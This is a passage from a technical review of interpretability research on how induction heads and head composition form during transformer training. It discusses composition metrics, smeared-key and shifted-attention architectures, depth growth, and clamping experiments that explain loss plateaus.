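| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | first-layer previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | induction heads form and use of context improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | no significant change found |

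Two second-layer heads eventually became induction heads. Their K-composition scores with first-layer heads began to rise near the start of LM2, soon after step 900. The first-layer heads didn't begin attending to the previous token until about step 6,500, and the prefix-matching scores of the future induction heads didn't begin rising until about step 8,500. During LM3 and LM4, the future induction heads kept composing with the two first-layer heads that became previous-token heads, while their K-composition scores with other first-layer heads fell.

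Hoogland and colleagues take this to suggest that the induction circuit starts to form well before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably change. If that is right, the phase change is less abrupt than it appears, and researchers could use the weights to predict it several thousand steps in advance.

This finding is based on little data. The published plot shows nine pairs, made from three heads in each layer. Two of the three first-layer heads later become previous-token heads, and the third is included for comparison. The plot's contrast between partners, whose scores stay high, and non-partners, whose scores fall, therefore depends on one first-layer head. The formula used for the plot also doesn't correct for chance.

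During LM2, the model's loss fell by 1.22 nats, it learned many common short sequences, and some second-layer heads began to attend to the previous token, though these heads can't pass information to an induction head in the same layer. The claim that composition came before any measurable change can therefore only mean any change that looks like induction. The early composition might instead have helped the model predict short sequences, since a second-layer head that helps to complete a common phrase could well use information about neighbouring tokens that a first-layer head has written.

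The early alignment might also have had no use. The model started to rely on its position embedding exactly at the boundary between LM1 and LM2, and by step 6,400 a single direction accounted for 94% of the embedding's variation. If many heads began to read and write along that direction, their composition scores would rise together. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the future induction heads at first composed with heads that did not become their partners.

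The main text defines the prefix-matching score as attention from the second A to B, but the appendix defines it as attention from the second A to the *first* A, which is how a duplicate-token head attends. The appendix definition is probably a mistake, since the heads in question behave like induction heads in other ways.

### What the future induction heads were doing first

Some of this can be checked, because *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) studied the heads of the same type of model one at a time. The refined coefficient estimates how much the loss rises when small random changes affect only one component, such as a single head, while the rest of the model stays fixed. A low value means that many settings of the head's weights would work about equally well, so specifying what the head does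 takes relatively little information.

The heads' curves look similar early in training, then separate. An algorithm that groups the curves purely by shape recovers the types of head that the researchers had identified from behaviour. Induction heads end with low values, as we'd expect of heads that follow one simple rule. Heads that memorise many multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps in them, have the highest values.

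The two induction heads end with almost the same value on general text. When Wang and colleagues measured them on computer code, one had a clearly higher value than the other, and the texts on which removing it hurt the model's predictions most contained more punctuation and special characters. The two heads also start to contribute to in-context learning at different times. Averaging over a model's induction heads would hide these differences.

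At step 8,500, just as LM4 began, the heads that later became induction heads and previous-token heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams. The two-layer model also behaved much like a one-layer model until around LM3.

This makes the account of foundations harder to accept as it stands. The K-composition scores were already elevated for most of LM2, yet the model was doing little that a one-layer model couldn't do. Either the heads weren't using the alignment or they were using it for multigrams. The alignment may still have made the induction circuit easier to form later, but the curves can't show that.

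The theory behind the refined coefficient assumes that the weights sit at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the coefficient's ranking of the heads more than its values. The coefficient also describes only one head at a time, so two heads whose curves change together aren't necessarily shown to be connected.

### One joint jump in a copying task

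The early alignment doesn't appear when copying is the only thing to learn. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head in each layer, so there was only one pair to measure. Each 64-token training sequence contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appeared twice, with random tokens around it. Some tokens were much more common than others.

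They also tested the model on sequences where every token was equally common and the repeated segment had 25 tokens. A model that had learned to copy would pass this test, unlike one that had only learned which tokens were common.

Song and colleagues used two measures of the weights. Both start from the first head's OV matrix and the second head's QK matrix. The diagonal score takes their product, $M = W_{QK} W_{OV}$, and compares its diagonal with the rest:

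$$z = \frac{\text{mean of the diagonal entries of } M - \text{mean of all entries of } M}{\text{standard deviation of all entries of } M}$$

For random weights, $z$ is close to zero. For a multiple of the identity matrix, which preserves the direction of every vector, it is $\sqrt{d-1}$. Since the mean of the diagonal is the trace divided by $d$, $z$ is related to the measure Olsson and colleagues used. It tests for matching as well as reading, though it doesn't involve the embeddings of actual tokens.

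Their other measure compares the 10-dimensional subspace the first head writes to most strongly with the 10-dimensional subspace the second head's keys read from most strongly. The score is the cosine of the smallest angle between the subspaces, so a single shared direction gives the maximum of 1. Because the score depends only on the best match, two random subspaces of this size in a 256-dimensional stream would typically score around 0.35, well above zero. Song and colleagues got similar results when they averaged over the directions instead.

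For roughly the first 2,000 steps, the model mostly predicted the most common tokens regardless of the sequence, and both weight scores stayed near their random starting values. Then the errors dropped on both tests, and at the same time a strong diagonal appeared in the product and the subspaces lined up. A one-layer model trained on the same data never learned to copy.

This need not contradict the results from Hoogland and colleagues, whose heads composed thousands of steps before they did anything recognisable as induction. The random tokens in the copying task contain no common phrases, so only induction would have led the two heads to align. K-composition scores also rise when a head starts to read another's output for any purpose, while the diagonal score rises only once the path matches identical tokens. Computing both scores on the same checkpoints would show how much of the disagreement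 comes from the choice of measure. The models differ in other ways too, including how they represent position, so comparing the two results can't settle why they differ.

### Tracking composition in larger models

Recent evidence from ordinary language models with MLP layers points to yet another order. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) follows two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, across 22 public checkpoints each. At step 0, K-composition was at its baseline in both. In each model, the strongest previous-token head's attention to the previous token rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. K-composition between that head and the induction heads rose afterwards, between roughly 1 and 4 billion tokens, the same window in which induction behaviour appeared.

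In both Pythia models, the previous-token head formed before the connection, whereas in the 3-million-parameter model the connection seemed to form first. Theorists also disagree about which part of the circuit forms first. The agreement between the two Pythia models is encouraging because they differ in size and random starting weights. But there are no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, a gap of about a billion tokens, and most of the rise in previous-token attention happened then. A modest early increase in composition could easily fall inside that gap.

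*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* also measures the connection between each model's eventual previous-token head and its induction heads. Because this again works backwards from the end of training, the curves would miss any pair of heads that was connected early on but later lost that connection.

No published study appears to have tracked composition scores through the training of a model larger than 410 million parameters. The closest study, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), follows individual heads in two models of about 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. It scores each head by where it attends and by how much it contributes to copying, as measured by intervening on the head. Neither score shows which earlier heads a head reads from.

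The small number of training runs is as much of a limitation as the size of the models. Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model from five random starts and found the first four stages in every run, but they checked only the loss and the local learning coefficient. The composition scores come from one run. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares the development of previous-token attention across nine training runs of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A better test could use the same checkpoints to compute composition scores for all 36 runs.

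### When the formula and the model disagree

The K-composition score also has a problem that more runs wouldn't fix. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) tested the score on a small public two-layer model in which two previous-token heads should connect to the top induction head. One of those pairs scored high, but the other scored low, and many pairs with no known connection scored fairly high.

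They trace this partly to the uneven spectra discussed above, since a few strong directions can dominate the score. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength and measures only the overlap between the subspace one head writes to and the subspace another reads:

$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

Here the $\theta_i$ are the angles between matched directions in the two subspaces. The result measures how many dimensions the subspaces share, from 0 to $r$, and averages $r^2/d$ for random subspaces. In the two-layer model, it was high for both expected pairs and low for all others.

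In the smallest GPT-2, the two measures agree well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for K-composition. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation is −0.11. Part of that drop occurs because selecting pairs that are extreme on at least one measure weakens the correlation. Still, researchers usually care about the top pairs, where the choice of formula matters most. The projection kernel has the opposite weakness to the composition score, because it gives equal weight to directions a head barely uses and directions it uses constantly. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied it to finished models rather than to checkpoints.

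Layer normalisation also complicates the measurement of composition. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, partly with a learned multiplier for each coordinate. A researcher can leave these multipliers separate or fold them into the weights of the heads. Folding them in does not change the model's predictions, but Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this sort of preprocessing substantially changes the composition scores. The multipliers also change during training, so a curve that leaves them out can miss a real change in what a head reads.

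Normalisation also divides by the overall size of the stream, so the effect of an earlier head's output depends on how large it is relative to the rest of the stream. But the composition score divides out the size of both matrices, so a head that writes almost nothing can still have a high score.

Rotary position encoding, which Pythia and the copying model of Song and colleagues both use, is another reason the formula doesn't match the model exactly. It inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ omits this rotation, so it describes the head exactly only when the distance is zero.

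Two heads' weights can therefore align without the heads using that alignment. The composition score includes the earlier head's OV circuit but not its attention pattern, so a head that writes to the right directions scores just as high if it attends to the wrong tokens. This may happen in Hoogland and colleagues' model between steps 900 and 6,500.

Song and colleagues tested whether fully trained language models use this alignment by breaking it. They extracted a small shared subspace of the residual stream from the induction heads' QK matrices. This subspace had 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the stream's dimensions in the other models. They then edited a quarter of all the attention heads. Accuracy on a copying task fell sharply when those heads could no longer read this subspace, but only slightly when they could read nothing else.

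They also swapped QK matrices among the induction heads, which did little harm, but replacing them with the QK matrices of random heads did a lot of harm. So in a large model, the previous-token heads and induction heads seem to communicate through a shared channel, and a high score for one pair may be weak evidence of which particular heads depend on each other.

Running the removal test on checkpoints would show when a model begins to depend on that channel. In the small model of Hoogland and colleagues, the most useful checkpoint to test would be around step 5,000, when the composition scores had risen but the induction heads had not yet formed. If removing the shared directions at that point harmed the prediction of common phrases, the early composition was serving a purpose other than induction. If removing them harmed nothing, the heads were aligned but not yet using the connection.

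## Changing the architecture: smeared keys and later designs

If induction heads form late because they depend on composition, a model that doesn't need composition should form them sooner. Olsson and colleagues tested this by altering the transformer so that one head can do the work of the whole induction circuit. Ordinary checkpoints can't test it because they all come from models that need composition.

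### How smearing puts A into the key at B

An ordinary head computes the key at each position from that position's vector alone. In the smeared-key architecture, each head mixes this key with the one from the position before:

$$\hat{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single number the head learns during training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first token has nothing before it, so its key stays the same. Smearing adds 12 parameters to a one-layer model with 12 heads.

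Take the sequence A B … A. With smearing, part of the key at B *is* the key of A, even in the first layer. Each new attention score is a mixture of two old ones:

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sigma(\alpha)\,s_{ij} + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,s_{i,j-1}$$

Suppose a head has learned to match identical tokens. Without smearing, it attends from the second A to the first, as a duplicate-token head does. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to zero, the high score moves one position to the right, so the head attends to B instead. The values aren't smeared, so the head copies B.

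Suppose a match between A's query and A's key scores 10, and every other pair of tokens scores 0. At $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.1$, position B scores $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the first A scores $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$. After the softmax, B gets about 3,000 times as much attention as the first A. At $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.5$, both score 5. The second A can also attend to itself with a score of 5, so B gets at most a third of the attention. The head therefore still has to learn a suitable $\alpha$.

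K-composition achieves the same result less directly, because it needs two heads with compatible weights. A head with smeared keys can match a token A with an earlier A using the same weights that would find a duplicate token.

### What the smeared models learned

Olsson and colleagues trained smeared models with one and two layers, using ordinary models with the same proportions and training as controls. If induction heads are the main source of the improvement in using context, the one-layer smeared model should go through the phase change, and the two-layer one might do so early. If induction heads are only one of several sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

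The one-layer smeared model went through the phase change, while its control never did. The two-layer smeared model went through it earlier than its control. In both cases, induction heads formed at the same time as the model got better at using context. This is better evidence than the timing in ordinary runs because the smeared models and their controls had the same learning-rate warm-up, so the warm-up can't explain the difference.

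The two-layer result suggests that the need for composition delays the formation of induction heads. It doesn't show which part of composition is slow, because smearing removes both the need to learn previous-token attention and the need to match two heads' weights. Separating these parts requires a model that is given one of them and has to learn the others, as in the clamping experiments from *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024).

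Smeared keys could also help with tasks other than induction. For example, a head could favour "York" when it follows "New", because the key at "York" now contains information about both words. Some of the improvement might come from such uses, but it is unlikely that all of it does, because the timing of the induction heads shifted to match.

Composition between heads can't be the only reason the phase change is so sudden, because a smeared one-layer model also has a phase change, even though it has no earlier head to read from. The change may be sudden because a single head gains little from matching, copying or a suitable $\alpha$ until it has all three.

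The models are small, and each was trained only once. Having a single run matters more for the two-layer comparison, because nobody knows how much the timing would vary between identical models with different random starts. In the one-layer comparison, one model has a phase change and the other has none. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as weak evidence about large models. It shows that induction heads are enough to produce the improvement, but larger models may have additional mechanisms, or may replace induction heads with something else later in training.

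### Why an ordinary single layer has to be large

The earlier argument that one layer is not enough applied only to a single head. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that even a layer with many heads followed by an MLP cannot solve the task unless the layer is large.

In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. For a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision to solve this on every sequence of length $n$, it must satisfy

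$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

This means the product $hmp$ has to grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and about $\log n$ bits of precision, as long as the vocabulary has no more than $n$ tokens. The one-layer model therefore has to be exponentially larger.

The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ and wants to know the bit $f_{i^*}$. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, and only she can send a message. She has to send at least $k$ bits, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message.

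Alice and Bob then build a sequence for the transformer by interleaving what they know:

$$e_1,\, f_1,\, e_2,\, f_2,\, \dots,\, e_k,\, f_k,\, ?$$

Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e_i$ to 0. The final "?" appears once earlier, immediately before $f_{i^*}$, so the correct output at the last position is the bit Bob wants.

In one layer, the key and value at each $f_i$ depend only on that bit and its position, so Alice can compute her half of each head's attention without knowing Bob's half. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her values ($m$ numbers) and the logarithm of their total weight (one number). Bob combines these with his own half and computes the transformer's output. Alice's message is $hmp$ bits long, up to a constant factor, and it must contain at least $k$ bits. Since $n = 2k+1$, the bound follows.

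The argument puts no limit on the computation after attention, so even an enormous MLP wouldn't help. The argument doesn't apply to two layers, because the second layer's key at $f_i$ can depend on $e_i$, which only Bob knows. It doesn't apply to smeared keys either, because the key at $f_i$ includes part of the key at $e_i$, so Alice can't compute her half alone.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers can also represent induction heads that match on any fixed number of preceding tokens, not just one. Earlier constructions for the general case used three layers.

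The lower bound as stated doesn't rule out induction in the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained. Those models have 12 heads and 768 dimensions, so $hmp$ is about 147,000 if we assume 16-bit precision. A sequence that filled their 8,192-token context would require Alice to send only about 4,100 bits. (A version for large vocabularies would be stricter, because each of Alice's tokens would carry more bits.) The models' failure to learn induction must therefore be at least partly due to what training finds, not just to what one layer can represent.

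Experiments on one-layer models give mixed results. In a test of recall over 500 tokens, Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, found that a one-layer transformer succeeded once it was 128 dimensions wide, while 16 dimensions were enough for two layers. The wide model can gather most of the context into one position and use the MLP to extract the answer, which is the kind of large solution that the theorem allows. But Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, found that a one-layer model with 1,024 dimensions struggled to learn induction over a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. The tasks differ, so the two results don't directly conflict, but they show that extra width doesn't guarantee success.

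### Shifting the values as well

Xu and colleagues, at the AI company Baichuan, developed an alternative to smeared keys that also gives each head access to the previous token's value:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

Each head has its own four coefficients, and training can make them negative or larger than one. For induction, a head should match on the previous token's key but copy the current token's value, so it needs large $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1$.

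They proved that one such head can represent an idealised induction head exactly, while a known two-layer construction only approximates it and uses twice the width. This comparison of two constructions doesn't prove that an ordinary two-layer model needs the extra width.

In the 8,000-token experiment, the one-layer shifted model and an ordinary two-layer model both learned induction perfectly, but the shifted model did so much faster. Using four layers in the ordinary model didn't make it any faster. This suggests that the delay comes from having to connect heads, and that giving a model more heads to choose from doesn't remove it.

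Shifting also made no difference when the models had to memorise which third token follows a given pair. We would expect this if shifting helps specifically with induction, since memorising a fixed table doesn't require finding anything in the context.

Xu and colleagues then trained language models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters.

| Model | Training tokens | Average benchmark score, ordinary | Average benchmark score, shifted |
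|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9B | 340 billion | 32.5 | 36.5 |
| 2.9B | 500 billion | 36.5 | 38.6 |
| 19B | 160 billion | 36.4 | 37.7 |
| 19B | 200 billion | 38.1 | 38.8 |

The smaller shifted model reached the ordinary model's final average benchmark score with about a third fewer tokens. That figure is rough because individual benchmark scores varied by several points between checkpoints. The training loss is steadier evidence. The shifted model had the lower loss in all five pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models with different random seeds.

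These results don't show that better induction caused the gains in the large models, because shifting also made training more stable. At a learning rate of 0.01, the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged with all five seeds, while the shifted model diverged with none. More stable training might improve a model in many ways unrelated to induction.

The 2.9-billion-parameter model has 128 pairs of key and value heads. Their learned coefficients start out random, so about 32 pairs should begin with the arrangement that suits induction, relying more on the previous token's key and the current token's value. After 500 billion tokens, only 17 pairs had this arrangement. Another 9 had the reverse, and the other 102 took their key and value mainly from the same token. A model may need only a few induction heads, but anything the other heads gain from shifting is probably unrelated to induction.

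### Canon layers and the benefit in deeper models

Allen-Zhu's Canon layers, named after the musical form in which a melody returns after a delay, mix in information from three preceding tokens instead of one:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each coordinate has its own weight, so some coordinates can carry mostly the previous token while others carry mostly the current one. This is closer to what a previous-token head does than adding two whole keys together is. Canon layers can go before attention, before the MLP, inside the MLP, or on the queries, keys and values. In the 500-token recall test, a one-layer model with Canon layers succeeded with 16 dimensions, as did the two-layer model.

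The larger gains came on a task that requires a model to follow a chain of links listed in its context. On one version, ordinary transformers almost always failed to follow four links, while the same transformers with Canon layers followed eight links more than half the time.

Allen-Zhu argues that the shortcut for induction can't explain this gain, since it saves at most one attention layer. Using Canon layers in just the first block recovered only a small part of the gain. On a harder version of the task, models with and without Canon layers learned to follow a single link at almost the same speed, and the difference appeared only for longer chains.

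That last result isn't a good test of whether local mixing speeds up ordinary induction, although it seems to contradict the speed-up that Xu and colleagues found. Following a single link is much like induction, but each item on the harder task had a name five to seven tokens long. One Canon layer reaches back only three tokens, so it couldn't put a whole name into the key of the token after it.

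Allen-Zhu's explanation concerns how training signals travel between tokens. To learn longer chains, a model has to change what its lower layers store at earlier tokens. Attention can carry the training signal back to those tokens only after it has learned where to attend, whereas a Canon layer connects neighbouring positions directly from the start. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't measure the signal. If it is right, local mixing helps deep models partly by making later composition easier to learn, not only by replacing the previous-token head.

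### Do trained models use the shortcut for induction?

Models with a built-in path between neighbouring tokens learn to use it for the first step of induction. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) examined two alternatives to the standard transformer, Based and Mamba, which both include short convolutions. A short convolution, like a Canon layer, is a weighted sum over a few neighbouring positions. The models had to recall the value paired with a given key earlier in the text. The experiment corrupted the key, then restored the convolution's original output at one position at a time to see where the information about the key had gone.

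In Based, the convolution moved information about each key to its value, as a previous-token head would. Only one Mamba model did the same, while most of the successful Mamba models moved the information to the *next* key in the list. A local path therefore makes the first step easier but doesn't determine exactly how a model performs it.

### Local mixing in large models

The largest controlled test of local mixing is in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026). It compared eight pairs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. In every pair, the model with Canon layers had the higher benchmark average. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 28% fewer tokens. Canon layers originally made each training step about 13% slower, but a more efficient implementation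 cut this to 2 to 3%.

The Canon models also applied rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the comparison tests the two changes together. In one test, 1.3-billion-parameter models had to recall a birth year from among about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The ordinary model was right 39.8% of the time, and the Canon version 93.1%. Some of these prompts were longer than the 4,096-token training length, beyond which ordinary rotary encoding often breaks down. The gain might therefore come as much from handling longer texts as from better retrieval. The study also did not track induction heads during training, so it shows faster learning overall but not earlier composition.

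Some very large models now use similar designs. Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, has four short convolutions in each layer, each covering four tokens. According to the guide from vLLM, software for running language models, they act on the keys, the values, and the attention and MLP outputs. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives the intuition that they handle local information and leave attention free for other work. Another open model, Marin 535B-A23B, uses short convolutions on its keys and on its attention and MLP outputs.

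Raschka, who compares the designs of open models, says he has seen short convolutions in every block less often in models of this size. They are more common in hybrids that combine standard attention with recurrent layers, such as Qwen3-Next and Falcon-H1, because the recurrent layers already contain them. Inkling also replaces rotary encoding with a different system, so its performance doesn't show how much the convolutions contribute.

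### Copying layers that already contain induction heads

Depth growth instead lets a model learn induction while it is shallow, then adds copies of its layers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) started with a four-layer model and repeatedly duplicated four of its central layers until it had 36. After each duplication, the copies trained independently. The finished model had about 3 billion parameters. Growing it took an estimated 26% less computation than training all 36 layers from the start.

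Kapl and colleagues took the 12 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores at the end of training and traced them back through the duplications. All 12 came from four heads in the original four-layer model. Two of those four already had high scores before the first duplication, and ten of the final 12 descended from them. The other two started with low scores, and their descendants became induction heads later.

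The final heads also tend to have the same index within their layers, and those layers are separated by multiples of four, the number of layers added each time. The ordinary 36-layer model has no such pattern. Because this analysis starts from the finished model, it would miss any early induction head whose copies all faded.

A copied induction head can keep working because all layers read from the same residual stream. A copy placed higher up can still read what a previous-token head wrote lower down, provided nothing has overwritten it. The early duplications temporarily lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the scores recovered quickly with more training. Relearning a disrupted connection seems much easier than forming one from scratch.

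The same study looked at looping, in which a model runs the same layers more than once on each input. Looping gives heads another way to compose, because on the second pass a head can read what any head in the repeated layers wrote on the first. In principle, even a single layer with two heads could perform induction if the model ran it twice. The looped model in the main comparison had 28 distinct layers and ran eight of them twice. Its strong induction heads appeared in the same places in both passes.

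The grown and looped models' predictions improved more than the ordinary model's between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. This is partly an effect of the score, because both models predicted early tokens worse and so had more room to improve. After roughly the 1,000th token, however, the grown model had a real advantage, with a lower loss than the ordinary model. Removing large numbers of induction heads also hurt the grown and looped models' use of context more than the ordinary model's.

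It is less clear that growth itself makes models learn from context sooner. In a smaller experiment, models had to label pictures of handwritten characters. The labels changed in every sequence, so the models could answer only by using the examples in that sequence. Grown and looped models learned this earlier than an ordinary 12-layer model, but so did an ordinary four-layer model. The grown model had only four layers for its first 50,000 steps, so it may have learned earlier only because it was shallow.

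Kapl and colleagues also measured where the copied heads attend, but not which earlier heads they read from. The ten copied heads might all depend on the previous-token information that the two original heads used, or some might have started reading from different heads as the model grew.

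## Holding parts of the circuit fixed while the rest learns

Smeared keys remove the need for several parts of composition at once, but *What needs to go right for an induction head?* separates these parts by clamping, which means replacing one part of the circuit's computation with its ideal behaviour throughout training while the rest of the network learns as usual. If the loss still stays flat and then drops suddenly, the parts the network still has to learn must be causing this pattern.

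### A task that only context can solve

The model was an attention-only transformer with two layers, eight heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Each training sequence contained five items: an image of a handwritten character, its label, a different image, its label, and one of the two images again. The model had to predict the label of that last image. There were 50 characters and 5 labels. A separate pretrained network converted each image into a vector.

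The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model had to find the earlier copy of the image and read the label after it. This is the pattern A B … A, where A is an image and B is its label.

Guessing among all five labels would give 20% accuracy. The model soon reached 50% by learning to choose between the two labels in the sequence, then stopped improving. Later, its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as the second-layer heads became induction heads. It did almost as well with characters it had never seen and with pairs of labels that had never appeared together, so it hadn't simply memorised its 78,400 training sequences.

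Before the plateau, the model had therefore already learned to take labels from the context, but it couldn't tell which of the two labels was right.

### Five computations in one circuit

The researchers divided the induction circuit into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends from each label to the image just before it.
2. The same head copies that image's identity into the residual stream at the label.
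3. A second-layer head reads from the right directions in the stream. Its query comes from the final image, its key from what the first-layer head wrote, and its value from the label.
4. The second-layer head matches the query with the key that encodes the same image.
5. The second-layer head turns the label it attends to into a prediction.

The third computation is harder to clamp than it sounds because it includes K-composition. The researchers tried an obvious method, which was to freeze the first layer of a finished model and train a new second layer on top. They did this with first layers from three finished models. The new second layer learned much faster when the frozen layer came from a run with the same random starting weights.

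All three frozen layers contained previous-token heads, so the difference probably came from the directions those heads wrote to. A first layer had apparently adapted to the starting weights of the second layer it trained with. The random initialization therefore seems to influence which directions two heads use to pass information.

To avoid this problem, the researchers clamped activations (the values a network computes as it runs) instead of weights. For example, they could overwrite a head's attention pattern with a perfect one and still let the training signal reach everything else.

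### What each clamp leaves to learn

For these experiments, the researchers used the second-layer head that became the strongest induction head in the ordinary run.

| What the researchers supplied | What the model still had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | phase change lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| previous-token attention | first-layer copying, matching, copying to the output | almost the same phase change |
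| the whole first layer | matching, copying to the output | phase change lasting about 75,000 sequences |
| the first layer and matching | copying to the output | smooth exponential |
| copying to the output | the first layer, matching | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 sequences |
| the first layer and copying to the output | matching | close to exponential |

The paper gives these durations in iterations, but they must be numbers of training sequences, because a standard run used 1 million sequences in batches of 32, or only about 31,000 weight updates.

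Supplying perfect previous-token attention made surprisingly little difference, although researchers often use this attention to track the circuit's progress. Learning to look back one position is evidently not what slows the model's learning. Forcing *all* the first-layer heads to attend to the previous token made learning much slower. The researchers suspect that some of those heads normally help copy labels.

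To supply the whole first layer, they ran the network twice on each sequence. In the first run, the second layer received the embedding of the preceding image at each label and computed its attention from that. In the second run, it reused this attention but took its values from the ordinary embeddings. The second-layer head could then match images without having to learn where another head had written, much like a head with fully smeared keys.

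The model still went through a phase change, so matching and copying within one head are enough to cause one. The clamp also keeps the image and label separate, when normally they would be added together in the same stream. This makes the remaining task easier, so the shorter duration can't be attributed only to the time saved by not having to learn the first layer.

The researchers supplied matching by making the second-layer head attend only to the correct label. The loss then fell along a smooth exponential curve from the start. They supplied copying by using the head's attention scores for the two labels as their logits. A short plateau remained, but it mostly disappeared when they also supplied the first layer.

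The researchers treat an exponential curve as a sign that the remaining computations contain no separate parts waiting for each other. By this test, copying is one part and matching is another. Adding the first layer back to matching restores the plateau, so the first layer must be a further part. This gives three subcircuits:

- **First layer:** attending to the previous token and copying it forward.
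- **Matching:** reading the query and key from the right directions and comparing them.
- **Copying:** reading the label as a value and turning it into a prediction.

The evidence is weaker for the first layer than for the other two because no clamp left only the first layer to learn. The researchers infer that it acts as a single part from the effects of adding or removing it.

Composition connects the first layer to matching. With copying supplied, the model still had to learn both ends of that connection together, which was enough to cause a small plateau and a sudden drop. The full plateau also depends on copying, which earlier explanations had mostly treated as easy.

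The model can start learning to copy before matching is perfect. It could still learn when the researchers fixed the head's attention at 70% on the right label and 30% on the wrong one. As they made the attention less accurate, learning slowed, and its curve eventually changed from an exponential to the usual phase change. The model even learned quickly when the head attended only to the *wrong* label, by copying both labels from the context and subtracting the wrong one.

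### Why parts that multiply produce a plateau

A small mathematical model shows why learning three parts together is so much slower than learning each alone. The researchers used three vectors and a loss that depends on their product. The effect is easier to see with single numbers. Suppose that $k$ factors must multiply to give 1, and the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k)^2$$

If all the factors start at the same small value, they remain equal, and the loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x^k)^2$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, each factor grows at the rate

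$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{k-1}(1-x^k)$$

The term $x^{k-1}$ is the product of the other factors. While the factors are small, improving any one of them barely changes the loss, so each receives a weak training signal. As they grow, each strengthens the training signal for the others, and progress suddenly speeds up.

Suppose every factor starts at 0.01. Until $x$ gets close to 1, the second bracket is roughly 1 and we can ignore it.

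- With $k=1$, $x$ grows at a constant rate of about 1, so it needs about 1 unit of time.
- With $k=2$, the rate is about $x$. Growth is exponential and takes about $\ln(1/0.01) = 4.6$ units.
- With $k=3$, the rate is about $x^2$. Solving this gives a time of about $1/0.01 = 100$ units.

Clamping a factor means setting it to 1 from the start. With three factors, clamping one reduces the wait from 100 units to 4.6, and clamping two reduces it to 1 and removes the plateau. The transformer follows the same broad pattern, but the toy model can't predict the size of the effect. Supplying the first layer shortened the transformer's phase change by less than a factor of three, compared with about twenty in the toy model. The toy model's ratio also depends heavily on the starting value. If the factors start at 0.1, the wait is only about 10 units with three factors and 2.3 with two.

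The same scaling holds for a broad class of neural networks without attention. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves that the length of the first plateau depends on how many layers start with small weights. If $r$ layers start at scale $\varepsilon$, the length is roughly constant for $r=1$, grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$, and grows like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r \geq 3$. Adding layers that start at normal size changes only the constants. If this carries over to induction circuits, a part that already works for some other reason shouldn't prolong the plateau.

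The toy model also shows why clamping reveals things that checkpoints can't. If we set two of the three factors to their ideal values at each checkpoint of an ordinary run and measure the loss, the curve still drops suddenly, because the remaining factor grew slowly until the others had grown. Clamping the two factors from the beginning lets the remaining one learn at its own speed. The same difference appeared in the transformer, where tests on checkpoints correctly suggested that copying was quick to learn, but wrongly suggested that it had its own phase change.

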